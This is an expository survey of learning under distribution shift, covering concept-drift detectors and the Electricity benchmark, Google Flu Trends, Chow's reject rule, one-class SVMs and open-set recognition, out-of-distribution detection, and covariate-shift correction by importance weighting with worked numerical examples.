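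Wang, Fan and colleagues (2003) address this with the accuracy-weighted ensemble. They score each model on the most recent block and set its weight to the squared error of random guessing minus the model's own. With two equally common classes, random guessing has a squared error of 0.25, so a model with a squared error of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.15, and one with 0.30 gets no vote. This works well if the latest block resembles the next one, but a small block can give a misleading score.

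Kolter and Maloof's dynamic weighted majority doesn't use blocks. Each model starts with a weight of 1 and typically loses half its weight when it makes a mistake. The algorithm removes models whose weights fall below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, seven mistakes in a row are enough to remove a model when the others make none. The algorithm adds a new model when the ensemble as a whole makes a mistake, and it keeps training the models it has on new examples. Like the FLORA programs, it can't distinguish mistakes caused by noise from those caused by drift, so noisy labels can lead it to add and remove models unnecessarily.

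### What the electricity data could measure

Artificial datasets have a known moment of change, but it isn't clear how closely they resemble real drift. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* points out that anyone can simulate an infinite number of changes, but it is difficult to define which are realistic. Researchers therefore also wanted real data, and many chose electricity market prices from New South Wales, Australia.

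The dataset covers 45,312 half-hour periods from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price will be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours, using inputs such as time of day and electricity demand. Habits and seasons changed over the period, and the market expanded to include neighbouring areas. But Gama and colleagues acknowledge that the rule linking the inputs to the price may not have changed, and if it did, nobody knows when.

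Gama and colleagues tested DDM with a decision tree on the last day and the last week of the data. On the last day, its error rate was 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. They also tried over 130 different starting points for the training data and chose the best one using the test labels. DDM matched that result, which they called an excellent indicator of its performance. However, a day contains only 48 half-hours, so the three error rates correspond to 5, 9 and 6 mistakes. The last week has 336 half-hours and is more informative, though it is still only one week. DDM made about 67 mistakes there, compared with 79 for the tree trained on all the earlier data and 83 for the one trained on the last year.

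Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found a more serious problem. The labels come in long runs, so a high price is usually followed by another high price half an hour later. A rule that ignores every input and repeats the last label is right 85.3% of the time. If the labels were independent, it would be right only 51% of the time. Žliobaitė collected published accuracies for this dataset and reran several methods with MOA, a software package for data streams. The table shows some results from each.

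| Method | Published accuracy | Accuracy in Žliobaitė's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 89.6% (part of the data) | 82.7% |
| Learn++.CDS, an ensemble | 88.5% | – |
| Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble | – | 88.6% |
| **Repeating the last label** | **85.3%** | **85.3%** |
| Bagging with ADWIN | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| Dynamic weighted majority | 80.8% | – |
| ADWIN | 76.6% | – |
| Naive Bayes | – | 74.2% |
| Accuracy-weighted ensemble | – | 71.1% |
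| Always predicting the commoner label | – | 57.5% |

In *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) counted 16 published accuracies for new methods, and only 6 were higher than 85.3%. The highest published figure, 89.6%, matches DDM's result for the last day, when it got 43 of 48 predictions right. On the whole dataset, DDM did worse than repeating the last label.

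Runs of identical labels can make even a useless detector look good. Žliobaitė considered a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last restart. Random alarms, unrelated to drift, trigger the restarts. With no alarms, the classifier is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as alarms become more frequent, reaching 85% with an alarm after every case. A real detector that raises many false alarms could benefit in the same way, because each restart leaves the learner with only the latest labels. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore not good evidence that a method detects drift.

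The detectors may still be useful, since the data have drifting class proportions as well as runs, and Leveraging Bagging did beat the simple rule. But it is hard to tell how much of any method's accuracy comes from recognising changes in p(y|x). Bifet and colleagues suggest a measure called kappa plus, the share of the simple rule's mistakes that a classifier eliminates. It is about 22% for Leveraging Bagging in Žliobaitė's rerun and about −18% for DDM, which made more mistakes than the simple rule.

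Other datasets have the same problem. Bifet and colleagues found that repeating the last label is right 99% of the time on a popular set of network intrusion records. On a dataset of forest types, repeating the last label beat the two strong adaptive classifiers they tested, including Leveraging Bagging. They recommend comparing every method with this rule and propose giving classifiers information about the order of the labels as an extra input.

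### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the volume of certain Google searches to estimate how many people in the United States were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google built it to predict reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which appear after a delay. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) examined why the estimates went wrong.

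In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer wrote that the system overestimated flu by 130% at that winter's peak and had been far too high for three years. According to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–2014 season, the *Science* article had found strong evidence that the errors were seasonal and that errors in one period were related to errors in the next. This made them partly predictable.

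*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* gives two likely causes of the poor estimates. The first is that Google kept modifying its search engine, which could change what people searched for even if the amount of flu stayed the same. This would be concept drift, and the search engine would be what Widmer and Kubat call a hidden context, an unobserved condition on which the rule depends. The second is that the engineers left earlier CDC reports and the usual seasonal pattern out of their model. This would have made the estimates worse even without drift, and it removed the easiest way to correct for drift. Outsiders found it difficult or impossible to replicate Google's results, so they couldn't establish how much each cause contributed.

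As a fairly simple remedy, Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with the delayed CDC reports and kept recalibrating them. The result was substantially better than either source alone. They thought Google Flu Trends could have "largely healed itself" this way. As with the electricity prices, recent outcomes contained information that a more elaborate model had left out. The searches were still useful because they were available before the official figures for the same week.

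### When the labels arrive late

The electricity experiments assume that the learner receives the true label before making its next prediction. DDM needs true labels to calculate its error rate, ADWIN needs them when it monitors mistakes, and the ensembles use them to set their weights. Gama and colleagues note that in some applications users provide only part of this feedback.

For a lender, waiting to learn whether borrowers default can delay detection more than the detector itself does. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month and learns after a year whether each borrower has defaulted. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, as in the earlier example, DDM needs the outcomes of about 100 loans made after the change to detect it. The lender makes that many loans in three days but learns their outcomes only a year later, after making another 12,000 loans with the outdated model. A better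 detector could shorten this delay by a few days at most.

A lender can monitor applications without labels, but would miss a recession that raised default rates without changing who applied. To detect that without waiting for loan outcomes, the lender needs an earlier sign, such as missed payments in the first few months, and has to assume that the link between early missed payments and default has not also changed.

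## One-class classifiers and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A lender that monitors its applications needs to know when one is unlike anything in its records. Novelty detection can flag such an application because it uses only the inputs and judges each case separately. A program can then hand the case to a person before anyone acts on a prediction. A drift detector such as DDM cannot do this, because it relies on labels and on averages over many cases.

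### Chow's rule for refusing to answer

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and t for a refusal. If the most likely class has probability p given the input, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than t. With other loss values, according to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the best strategy is also to refuse when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing.

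For example, suppose a classifier uses one measurement, x, to separate two equally common classes, A and B. The measurement follows a normal distribution centred on −1 in class A and on 1 in class B, both with a standard deviation of 1. The odds in favour of B are e^(2x). If t is 0.2, the classifier refuses cases with x between −0.69 and 0.69, where neither class reaches a probability of 80%. It refuses a third of all cases, and the share of all cases that it gets wrong falls from 16% to 4.5%.

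Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the refusal rate. A case on the border of refusal has probability t of being wrong, so if we lower t slightly and the classifier refuses another 1% of cases, the error rate falls by t × 1%. Adding up these steps gives the error rate at any t without labels. This would be a convenient check in deployment, but both the check and the refusal rule rely on the classifier's probabilities being correct there. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

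If the measurement is instead 10, perhaps because a sensor is faulty or because the object belongs to some third class, the odds in favour of B are e^20, and the classifier gives B a probability of 99.9999998%. But B almost never produces such a value, since its density at 10 is about 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 0.24 at 0. The classifier's probabilities cover only the known classes and must sum to one, so they measure how much better B fits the input than A does, even if both fit it badly. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarises the problem as "uncertain is not unknown". Chow's rule rejects the ordinary input 0 because the classifier is uncertain about it, but accepts 10, which is unlike either class.

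### Density and the oil pipelines

In the early 1990s, engineers had trouble demonstrating that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, considered novel inputs an important potential source of errors. His application was monitoring the flow in pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes one method, in which gamma rays pass through the pipe along several lines and a network converts the readings into the proportions of the three substances. The substances can be arranged inside the pipe in many ways, so the training data could easily lack an arrangement that occurs later.

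A network trained to minimise squared error in effect minimises

∫ (f(x) − E[y|x])² p(x) dx

Where p(x) is close to zero, even a huge error adds almost nothing to the total, so training does little to correct the network there. Bishop therefore modelled the density of the training inputs and flagged new inputs where that density was low. A standard way to estimate a density is to put a small bell curve on every training input and average the curves. Roberts and Tarassenko, in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, used a mixture of bell curves that grows during training. They fitted it to "normal" states and applied it to detecting epileptic seizures.

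Bayes' rule shows what a density threshold assumes. If a share π of deployment cases come from some foreign distribution q(x), the probability that a case with input x is one of them is

πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

If foreign inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, q(x) is constant, so this depends only on p(x) and rises as p(x) falls. A density threshold is then the best possible rule.

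### The one-class support vector machine

Densities are hard to estimate when there are many input variables. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) took on the easier task of finding a region that contains most of the training distribution.

Their method starts from a measure of similarity between two inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/c)

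This is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and c sets how quickly it falls. It is also the dot product of two vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(x′), in a space with many more dimensions. All these vectors have length 1 and lie within 90° of each other, so a flat boundary can separate the training points from the origin. The one-class support vector machine looks for the boundary farthest from the origin, but lets some training points fall on the wrong side:

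minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w is the direction of the boundary, ρ/‖w‖ is its distance from the origin, and ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls short of it. The user chooses ν, between 0 and 1. The solution accepts a new input x as familiar if

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

The weights αᵢ sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νn). Training points with a positive weight are the support vectors, and only they affect the region. Every training point outside the region has the maximum weight.

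The parameter ν sets an upper limit on the fraction of training points outside the region and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 1/50. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 50 points can have that weight, so at most 5% of the training points lie outside the region. At least 50 points must share the total, so at least 5% are support vectors. At ν = 1 every point has the same weight, and the score is a density estimate made by averaging bell curves.

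Schölkopf and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, each an image of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained it only on zeros and tested it on new zeros and the other nine digits.

| ν | Training zeros outside | Support vectors | New zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| 5% | 3% | 6% | 91% | 7% |

At ν = 5%, the method rejected 93% of the other digits without having seen one in training. However, the guarantee covers only the training points. The method rejected 9% of new zeros, and the mathematics does not limit how many other digits it accepts. If all ten digits were equally common, the method would accept 91 zeros and 63 other digits out of 1,000 images. The guarantee also holds for any c, even one so small that the region shrinks to separate patches around individual training points. A user who has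 no foreign examples has little basis for choosing c.

Tax and Duin developed a closely related method that encloses the data in the smallest possible sphere. It minimises R² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ, where a is the centre and R the radius. With the similarity measure above, every Φ(x) has length 1, so the points closest to the centre are also those with the largest dot product with it. The sphere and the flat boundary therefore accept exactly the same inputs when C = 1/(νn). The two methods differ if we apply them directly to the original inputs, because a sphere encloses a finite region, whereas a flat boundary accepts everything on one side of it, however far away.

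### Open-set recognition

Ordinary two-class support vector machines also accept inputs at any distance. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, give the example of a machine that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon that falls on the dogs' side of the boundary counts as a dog, even if it is nowhere near any dog in the training data. They call a task "open set" if classes can appear in testing that were absent from training, and they measure how open it is:

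openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those that the system has to identify. If a system trains on 10 classes, has to identify those 10 and is tested on no others, openness is 0%. Openness rises to 18% with 20 classes in testing and to 57% with 100. The formula counts classes but ignores how similar they are, so ten unknown breeds of dog make a dog recogniser's task as open as ten unknown kinds of lorry. It also requires the number of classes in testing, which an experimenter knows but someone deploying a system usually doesn't.

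Open space is the part of the input space far from any known data. Scheirer and colleagues argue that we have no good basis for assigning any label there. They define open-space risk as the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space, measured within a large ball. In the example with classes A and B, suppose the known data lie between −4 and 4 and the ball runs from −20 to 20. A recogniser that accepts everything above 0 as class B accepts 20 units, 16 of them in open space, so the risk is 80%. If it accepts only values between 0 and 5, the risk is 20%.

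The aim is to minimise the open-space risk plus a constant times the error on the training data. Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine starts from the flat boundary of a support vector machine and adds a parallel one on the far side of the positive examples. It then moves both boundaries in or out to balance the two risks. In experiments on object recognition across two image collections, Caltech 256 and ImageNet, and on matching photographs of faces, the adapted machines compared well with existing one-class and two-class machines. But with more than one input, the slab between the boundaries still extends forever in the other directions, so the method reduces the open-space risk but does not eliminate it. *Towards Open Set* (2016) extended the idea to deep networks. Its OpenMax layer estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class, so the probabilities of the known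 classes no longer have to sum to one, and the paper proves that the open-space risk is bounded.

### Is unfamiliar the same as improbable or far away?

All these methods assume that unfamiliar inputs have a low density or lie far from the training data. But density depends on the scale used to measure the inputs. Suppose log wages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On the log scale, a wage of twice the median has about twice the density of a wage of a quarter of the median (0.31 against 0.15). On the money scale, with the median as the unit, the lower wage has about four times the density of the higher one (0.61 against 0.16). With a threshold of 0.2, the analyst would flag the lower wage on the log scale and the higher wage on the money scale. Distances and volumes also depend on the scale. So does the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are evenly spread, since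 they can't be evenly spread on both scales.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the ratio q(x)/p(x) does not have this problem, because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. They also show that a more accurate model of p(x) can be a worse detector. In their example, the training inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the foreign ones a normal distribution centred on 2. A perfect model of the training density ranks a foreign input as less likely than a training input 85.5% of the time, because it gives −2 the same density as 2. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, does so 92.1% of the time, because it gives larger values lower densities. However, choosing that model would require knowing where the foreign inputs were.

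The problem became clear with deep generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training data. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that some of these models assigned higher probability density to unfamiliar images than to their training images. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers.

This can happen even when a model has the density exactly right. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the centre, but practically all training inputs lie about 10 units away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. An input 5 units from the centre has a density more than 10¹⁶ times as high as a typical training input, but the training data would contain nothing like it. Nalisnick and colleagues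 gave a similar analysis, in which the house numbers varied less than the training images and fell within their range.

Novelty detectors also miss changes in the rule linking inputs to labels, like those in the STAGGER experiments, because the inputs still look familiar. To get around this when searching the postal data for odd cases, Schölkopf and colleagues added each image's label as extra inputs, so that an ordinary-looking digit with the wrong label could stand out. That works for cleaning old data, but a system in use doesn't have the labels yet.

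### Detectors for deep networks

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple baseline for deep networks: flag an input if its highest class probability is low. Chow's rule uses the same quantity, so the example of the measurement of 10 applies here too. Even so, Li and colleagues report that the baseline remains highly competitive with more elaborate methods, even on more sophisticated benchmarks. Researchers usually score such methods by the probability that the method rates a random foreign input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so random guessing scores 50%.

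Li and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to detect foreign inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Some methods measure whether the network is uncertain about the label, and others measure whether its internal features are far from those of the training data, but these are different questions from whether the input came from another distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A feature-distance method scored 53.7% at detecting the dogs as foreign. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped.

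A network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, because it can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet contain several objects, so a network trained on ImageNet has good reason to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty methods could tell such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the methods scored only about 60%. They also tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

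The usual repairs helped less than one might hope:

- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for foreign inputs close to the examples in it. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines could recognise bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a set of foreign images improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions.
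- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how unsure we should be about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although the foreign inputs are as foreign as ever.
- Larger models trained on more data did better, but the improvement on difficult cases was very slow.

The experiments are good evidence that these detectors can fail badly, but I don't think they establish everything the title claims.

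Li and colleagues call part of the error irreducible because even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and foreign images made mistakes. That classifier was linear, though, and a more flexible one might make fewer mistakes with the same features.

The detector's purpose also matters. Flagging a photograph that contains several objects is a false alarm if the goal is to identify where inputs come from, but a sensible refusal if the goal is to avoid wrong answers, as Chow's was. Similarly, in one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model used to judge whether one sentence follows from another fails if it is confident on a different collection of sentence pairs. The task is the same, so users may want that confidence. Li and colleagues themselves say that many applications need a model that handles mild covariate shift more than one that flags it.

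Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By the formula above, this requires an assumption about q(x), the distribution of foreign inputs. That assumption comes from the training examples in classifiers with an "anything else" class, and from the choice of units in density thresholds. A method that estimated the probability directly would still need one, and it is hard to see where a reliable one would come from for a self-driving car, since each surprise may be different from the last.

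Safety engineers use these detectors as one safeguard among several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the operational design domain, the conditions under which the developers claim a system is safe. A monitor checks for departures from these conditions during use, and the developers decide beforehand how the system should respond to an alert.

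Hodge and colleagues describe three kinds of sign that a traffic sign detector built for Europe might get wrong. The first is a Chinese sign, which is outside its domain. The second is a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. The third is a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn, because its developers chose the training settings for the best overall score. A novelty detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. The unlearned sign can closely resemble the training data, so the developers would have to find that failure by testing the model on labelled examples of each sign.

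## Shimodaira's regression example and importance weighting

A novelty detector has nothing to flag when every deployment case resembles some of the training cases and only the proportions have changed, as at the clinic's second site. The change can still matter, because a predictor that is the best compromise for one mix of cases may be a poor one for another. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed giving more weight to the training cases most typical of deployment. Later authors usually cite this paper for the term "covariate shift".

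### A straight line through a curve

Kanamori and Shimodaira present the paper's example in a chapter of the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. It has one input and one output, related by

y = −x + x³ + ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the deployment inputs one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. An analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a straight line to 100 training cases by least squares.

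No straight line matches this curve, so the linear model is misspecified and the best line depends on where the inputs lie. The curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises on either side. About 95% of deployment inputs lie on the falling stretch, but 44% of training inputs lie above 0.58, where the curve climbs steeply. With unlimited data, the best line slopes upward for the training distribution and downward for the deployment distribution.

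| Line | Average squared error in training | Average squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0.50x − 0.25 (best in training) | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| y = −0.73x (best in deployment) | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Nearly all of the 0.09 is noise that no predictor could remove. Someone who only checked whether the first line's error had increased in deployment would find that it had fallen from 0.47 to 0.29, and might not look for a better line.

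The remedy is to multiply each training case's squared error by the importance weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

before minimising the total. Here the weight is highest at x = −0.28, where it is 3.6, and it is only 0.01 at x = 1. The weighted fit therefore largely ignores the steep part of the curve. Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a weighted line to 100 simulated training cases and an ordinary line to 100 fresh deployment cases. The two lines were very similar, although the weighted fit used no deployment outputs. They point out that this kind of estimate was not new in statistics. Survey researchers already weighted each respondent by the inverse of the probability of selecting them.

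### Why the weights work

The method rests on a short identity. If p(y|x) is the same in both places, a predictor's expected loss in deployment is

∫∫ L(y, f(x)) p(y|x) p_deploy(x) dy dx

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) gives

∫∫ w(x) L(y, f(x)) p(y|x) p_train(x) dy dx = E_train[w(x) L(y, f(x))]

So the weighted average of the losses on the training distribution equals the unweighted average on the deployment distribution. This holds for any loss function and any predictor fixed in advance.

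In the clinic's training data, the rule that classifies everyone as healthy is wrong for 40 young and 60 old patients per 1,000. The weights are 0.75 for young patients and 2 for old patients, so the weighted error rate is (0.75 × 40 + 2 × 60)/1,000 = 15%, the rate calculated earlier for the second site.

The identity holds only under two conditions. First, p(y|x) must not change between training and deployment, so weights on recorded inputs can't correct for a loan officer's unrecorded impressions. Second, the training distribution must cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment, because otherwise w(x) divides by zero. If the first clinic has no records of children, reweighting its adult patients can't show how well a predictor works on children.

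### The cost in variance

Weighting makes an estimate depend more heavily on some cases than on others, and so makes it less precise. If the losses vary by the same amount at every input, the weighted average of n losses is as precise as a plain average of

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

losses. This is the effective sample size. For 1,000 clinic patients, 800 with a weight of 0.75 and 200 with a weight of 2, it is 1,000²/1,250 = 800. In the regression example, 100 training cases carry the information of about 42.

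The effective sample size can fall much further when the deployment inputs are more spread out than the training inputs. Suppose both follow normal distributions with the same mean, and v is the deployment variance divided by the training variance. The effective sample size is about n√(v(2 − v)). With 1,000 training cases, it is 866 at v = 1.5, 436 at v = 1.9 and 141 at v = 1.99. At v = 2, the variance of the weights becomes infinite. The weighted average still approaches the right value as the number of training cases grows, but one case far from the centre can have such a large weight that it dominates the total.

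Small changes in many inputs, each of which an analyst might consider harmless, can reduce the effective sample size just as much. If the mean of each of 20 independent, normally distributed inputs shifts by half a standard deviation, 1,000 training cases have an effective sample size of about 7.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned these observations into guarantees. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds M, and d₂ is the average of w² over the training distribution. For a predictor chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected deployment loss is at most the weighted training average plus

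2M ln(1/δ) / 3n + √(2 d₂ ln(1/δ) / n)

At the clinic, M is 2 and d₂ is 1.25. With 1,000 patients and δ = 5%, the margin is 9.1 percentage points, compared with 7.9 if nothing had shifted. The second term grows when a few cases carry most of the weight, because n/d₂ is the effective sample size. Cortes and colleagues also give a bound for weights with no upper limit, as long as d₂ is finite. It shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. If d₂ is infinite, neither bound is informative.

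### Choosing how much to weight

Because full weighting increases variance, it is best only with enough data. Shimodaira therefore raised the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every case counts equally, and at λ = 1 the weights are the full ratios. Values in between give a fit with some bias but lower variance than full weighting.

To choose λ, he derived a criterion that estimates the expected deployment loss:

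IC = −2 Σ w(xᵢ) ln p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ̂) + 2 tr(K H⁻¹)

Here θ̂ is the fit obtained with a given λ, and w is always the full weight. The first term measures how well that fit describes the training cases most relevant to deployment. It is too optimistic because the same cases produced the fit, so the second term adds a penalty. The matrix H measures how sharply the weighted loss curves around its minimum, and K measures how strongly individual cases influence the fit. If all the weights are 1 and the model is correct, K equals H, the trace is the number of parameters, and the formula becomes Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models. Shimodaira wrote short programs for the least-squares form, and a version dated December 1997 is available on his *LSIC HOME PAGE*.

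In the regression example, the first term falls as λ increases and the second rises. Their sum was lowest at λ = 0.56 on the simulated data. With unlimited data, this exponent would give a line of about y = −0.59x, with an average squared error in deployment of 0.096, compared with 0.094 for full weighting. Using λ = 0.56 instead of full weighting therefore adds almost no bias, and it increases the effective sample size by over a third, from 42 to 58.

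The criterion needs a model with a likelihood, which rules out many classifiers. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) offered a more general method. Ordinary cross-validation splits the training data into parts, trains on all but one, and measures the loss on the part left out. Under covariate shift, this estimates the loss on the training distribution instead of the deployment distribution. The importance-weighted version multiplies each held-out loss by w(x). Since a held-out case had no influence on the predictor it tests, the identity applies, and the estimate is unbiased for a predictor trained on the slightly smaller sample. This is true for any loss function and learning method.

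They tested weighted cross-validation by fitting a line to 150 noisy points from a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and deployment inputs on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing λ by ordinary cross-validation gave an average squared error of 0.356 in deployment. Weighted cross-validation gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 achievable by using the deployment outputs to choose λ. The difference was smaller in a simulated classification task, where the error rate was 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 10.8% with weighted.

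Sugiyama and colleagues also applied the method to brain-computer interfaces, which use electrodes on the scalp to detect, for example, which hand a person is preparing to move. Brain signals change between recording sessions, so a classifier trained in one session may do worse in the next. The study used 14 datasets from five people. With λ chosen by weighted cross-validation, a linear classifier made fewer errors than the unweighted version on five datasets, made more on one, and tied on eight. Its average error rate was 18.9%, compared with 19.6% for the unweighted version. Nearly all of the improvement came from one person's data, on which ordinary cross-validation chose λ equally well. The results suggest that partial weighting sometimes helps and seldom does much harm, but weighted cross-validation mattered far less here than in the simulations.

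### Estimating the weights

In the regression example, both input distributions are known, but in practice the analyst usually has only a sample of inputs from each. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other is unreliable, because densities are hard to estimate when there are many input variables, as the work on novelty detection showed, and division makes the errors worse. If the estimate of p_train(x), the denominator, is slightly too low where the true density is already low, the weight can be far too high. Researchers therefore looked for ways to estimate the ratio directly.

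Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed kernel mean matching. It chooses weights βᵢ so that the weighted training inputs have the same average features as the deployment inputs:

minimise ‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and an average βᵢ close to 1. Here the xᵢ are the n training inputs, the x′ⱼ are the m deployment inputs, and Φ maps an input to its features. If Φ only records whether a clinic patient is old or young, matching the averages requires 0.2 β_old = 0.4 and 0.8 β_young = 0.6, which gives the weights 2 and 0.75. With the same kind of high-dimensional Φ as in the one-class support vector machine, the averages determine the whole distribution, so with unlimited data the solution is the true ratio.

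The calculation needs only the similarities between pairs of inputs. A training case gets a high weight if many deployment cases are close to it and few other training cases are close to those same deployment cases. The limit B prevents any one case from dominating.

KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, comes from Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*. It represents the weight function as a sum of up to 100 bell curves centred on deployment inputs, with heights that cannot be negative. It then chooses the heights to

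maximise Σ ln w(x′ⱼ) over the deployment inputs

subject to the weights averaging 1 over the training inputs. This makes w(x) p_train(x) as close as possible to the deployment density, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the clinic, it means maximising 0.6 ln w_young + 0.4 ln w_old subject to 0.8 w_young + 0.2 w_old = 1, and the solution is again 0.75 and 2.

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) replaced the logarithm with a squared error in a method called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. The average squared difference between the estimated and true weights is unknown, but up to a constant, half of it equals

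½ E_train[ŵ(x)²] − E_deploy[ŵ(x)]

and the analyst can estimate both averages from unlabelled inputs. If ŵ is a sum of fixed curves with adjustable heights, minimising this expression only requires solving a set of linear equations.

A fourth method uses an ordinary classifier. The analyst mixes the two samples and trains the classifier to predict which one each input came from. If it gives input x a probability c(x) of being a deployment case, the weight is

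w(x) = (n/m) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With 1,000 patients from each clinic, 400 of the 600 old patients come from the second clinic, so the odds that an old patient comes from there are 400 to 200, or 2. For young patients, the odds are 600 to 800, or 0.75.

All these methods except the last require the analyst to choose a kernel or a set of curves, and a classifier has its own settings. The width of the bell curves is especially important. The analyst can't choose it just by checking which width gives the best final predictor, because under covariate shift that check requires the weights. KLIEP avoids this circularity because its objective is an average over deployment inputs. The analyst can hold back some of those inputs and choose the width that scores highest on them.

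### How much the weights helped

Sugiyama and colleagues compared KLIEP with three competing methods. They first drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution in up to 20 dimensions and 1,000 deployment inputs from the same distribution shifted by one unit. Weights calculated from separate density estimates became much less accurate as the number of dimensions grew. The direct methods tended to have smaller errors if their kernel widths were suitable.

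They then used five regression and four classification datasets, with 100 training cases and 500 deployment cases in each run. To create a shift, they picked one input variable at random and made cases with low values of that variable less likely to enter the deployment sample. They trained the same kind of kernel model with each set of weights and repeated the experiment 100 times per dataset. The table gives the average error across the nine datasets, as a multiple of the error without weighting.

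| Source of the weights | Relative error |
|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 |
| No weighting | 1.00 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 |
| Separate density estimates | 1.07 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 |

KLIEP had a lower average error than no weighting on every dataset, with improvements from 1% to 14%. These are modest gains reported by the method's inventors, and half of the other rows in the table show higher error than no weighting. Random variation between samples also affected the error more than the weighting did. Across the datasets, the standard deviation between runs averaged about 0.35 for KLIEP, nearly six times the average improvement.

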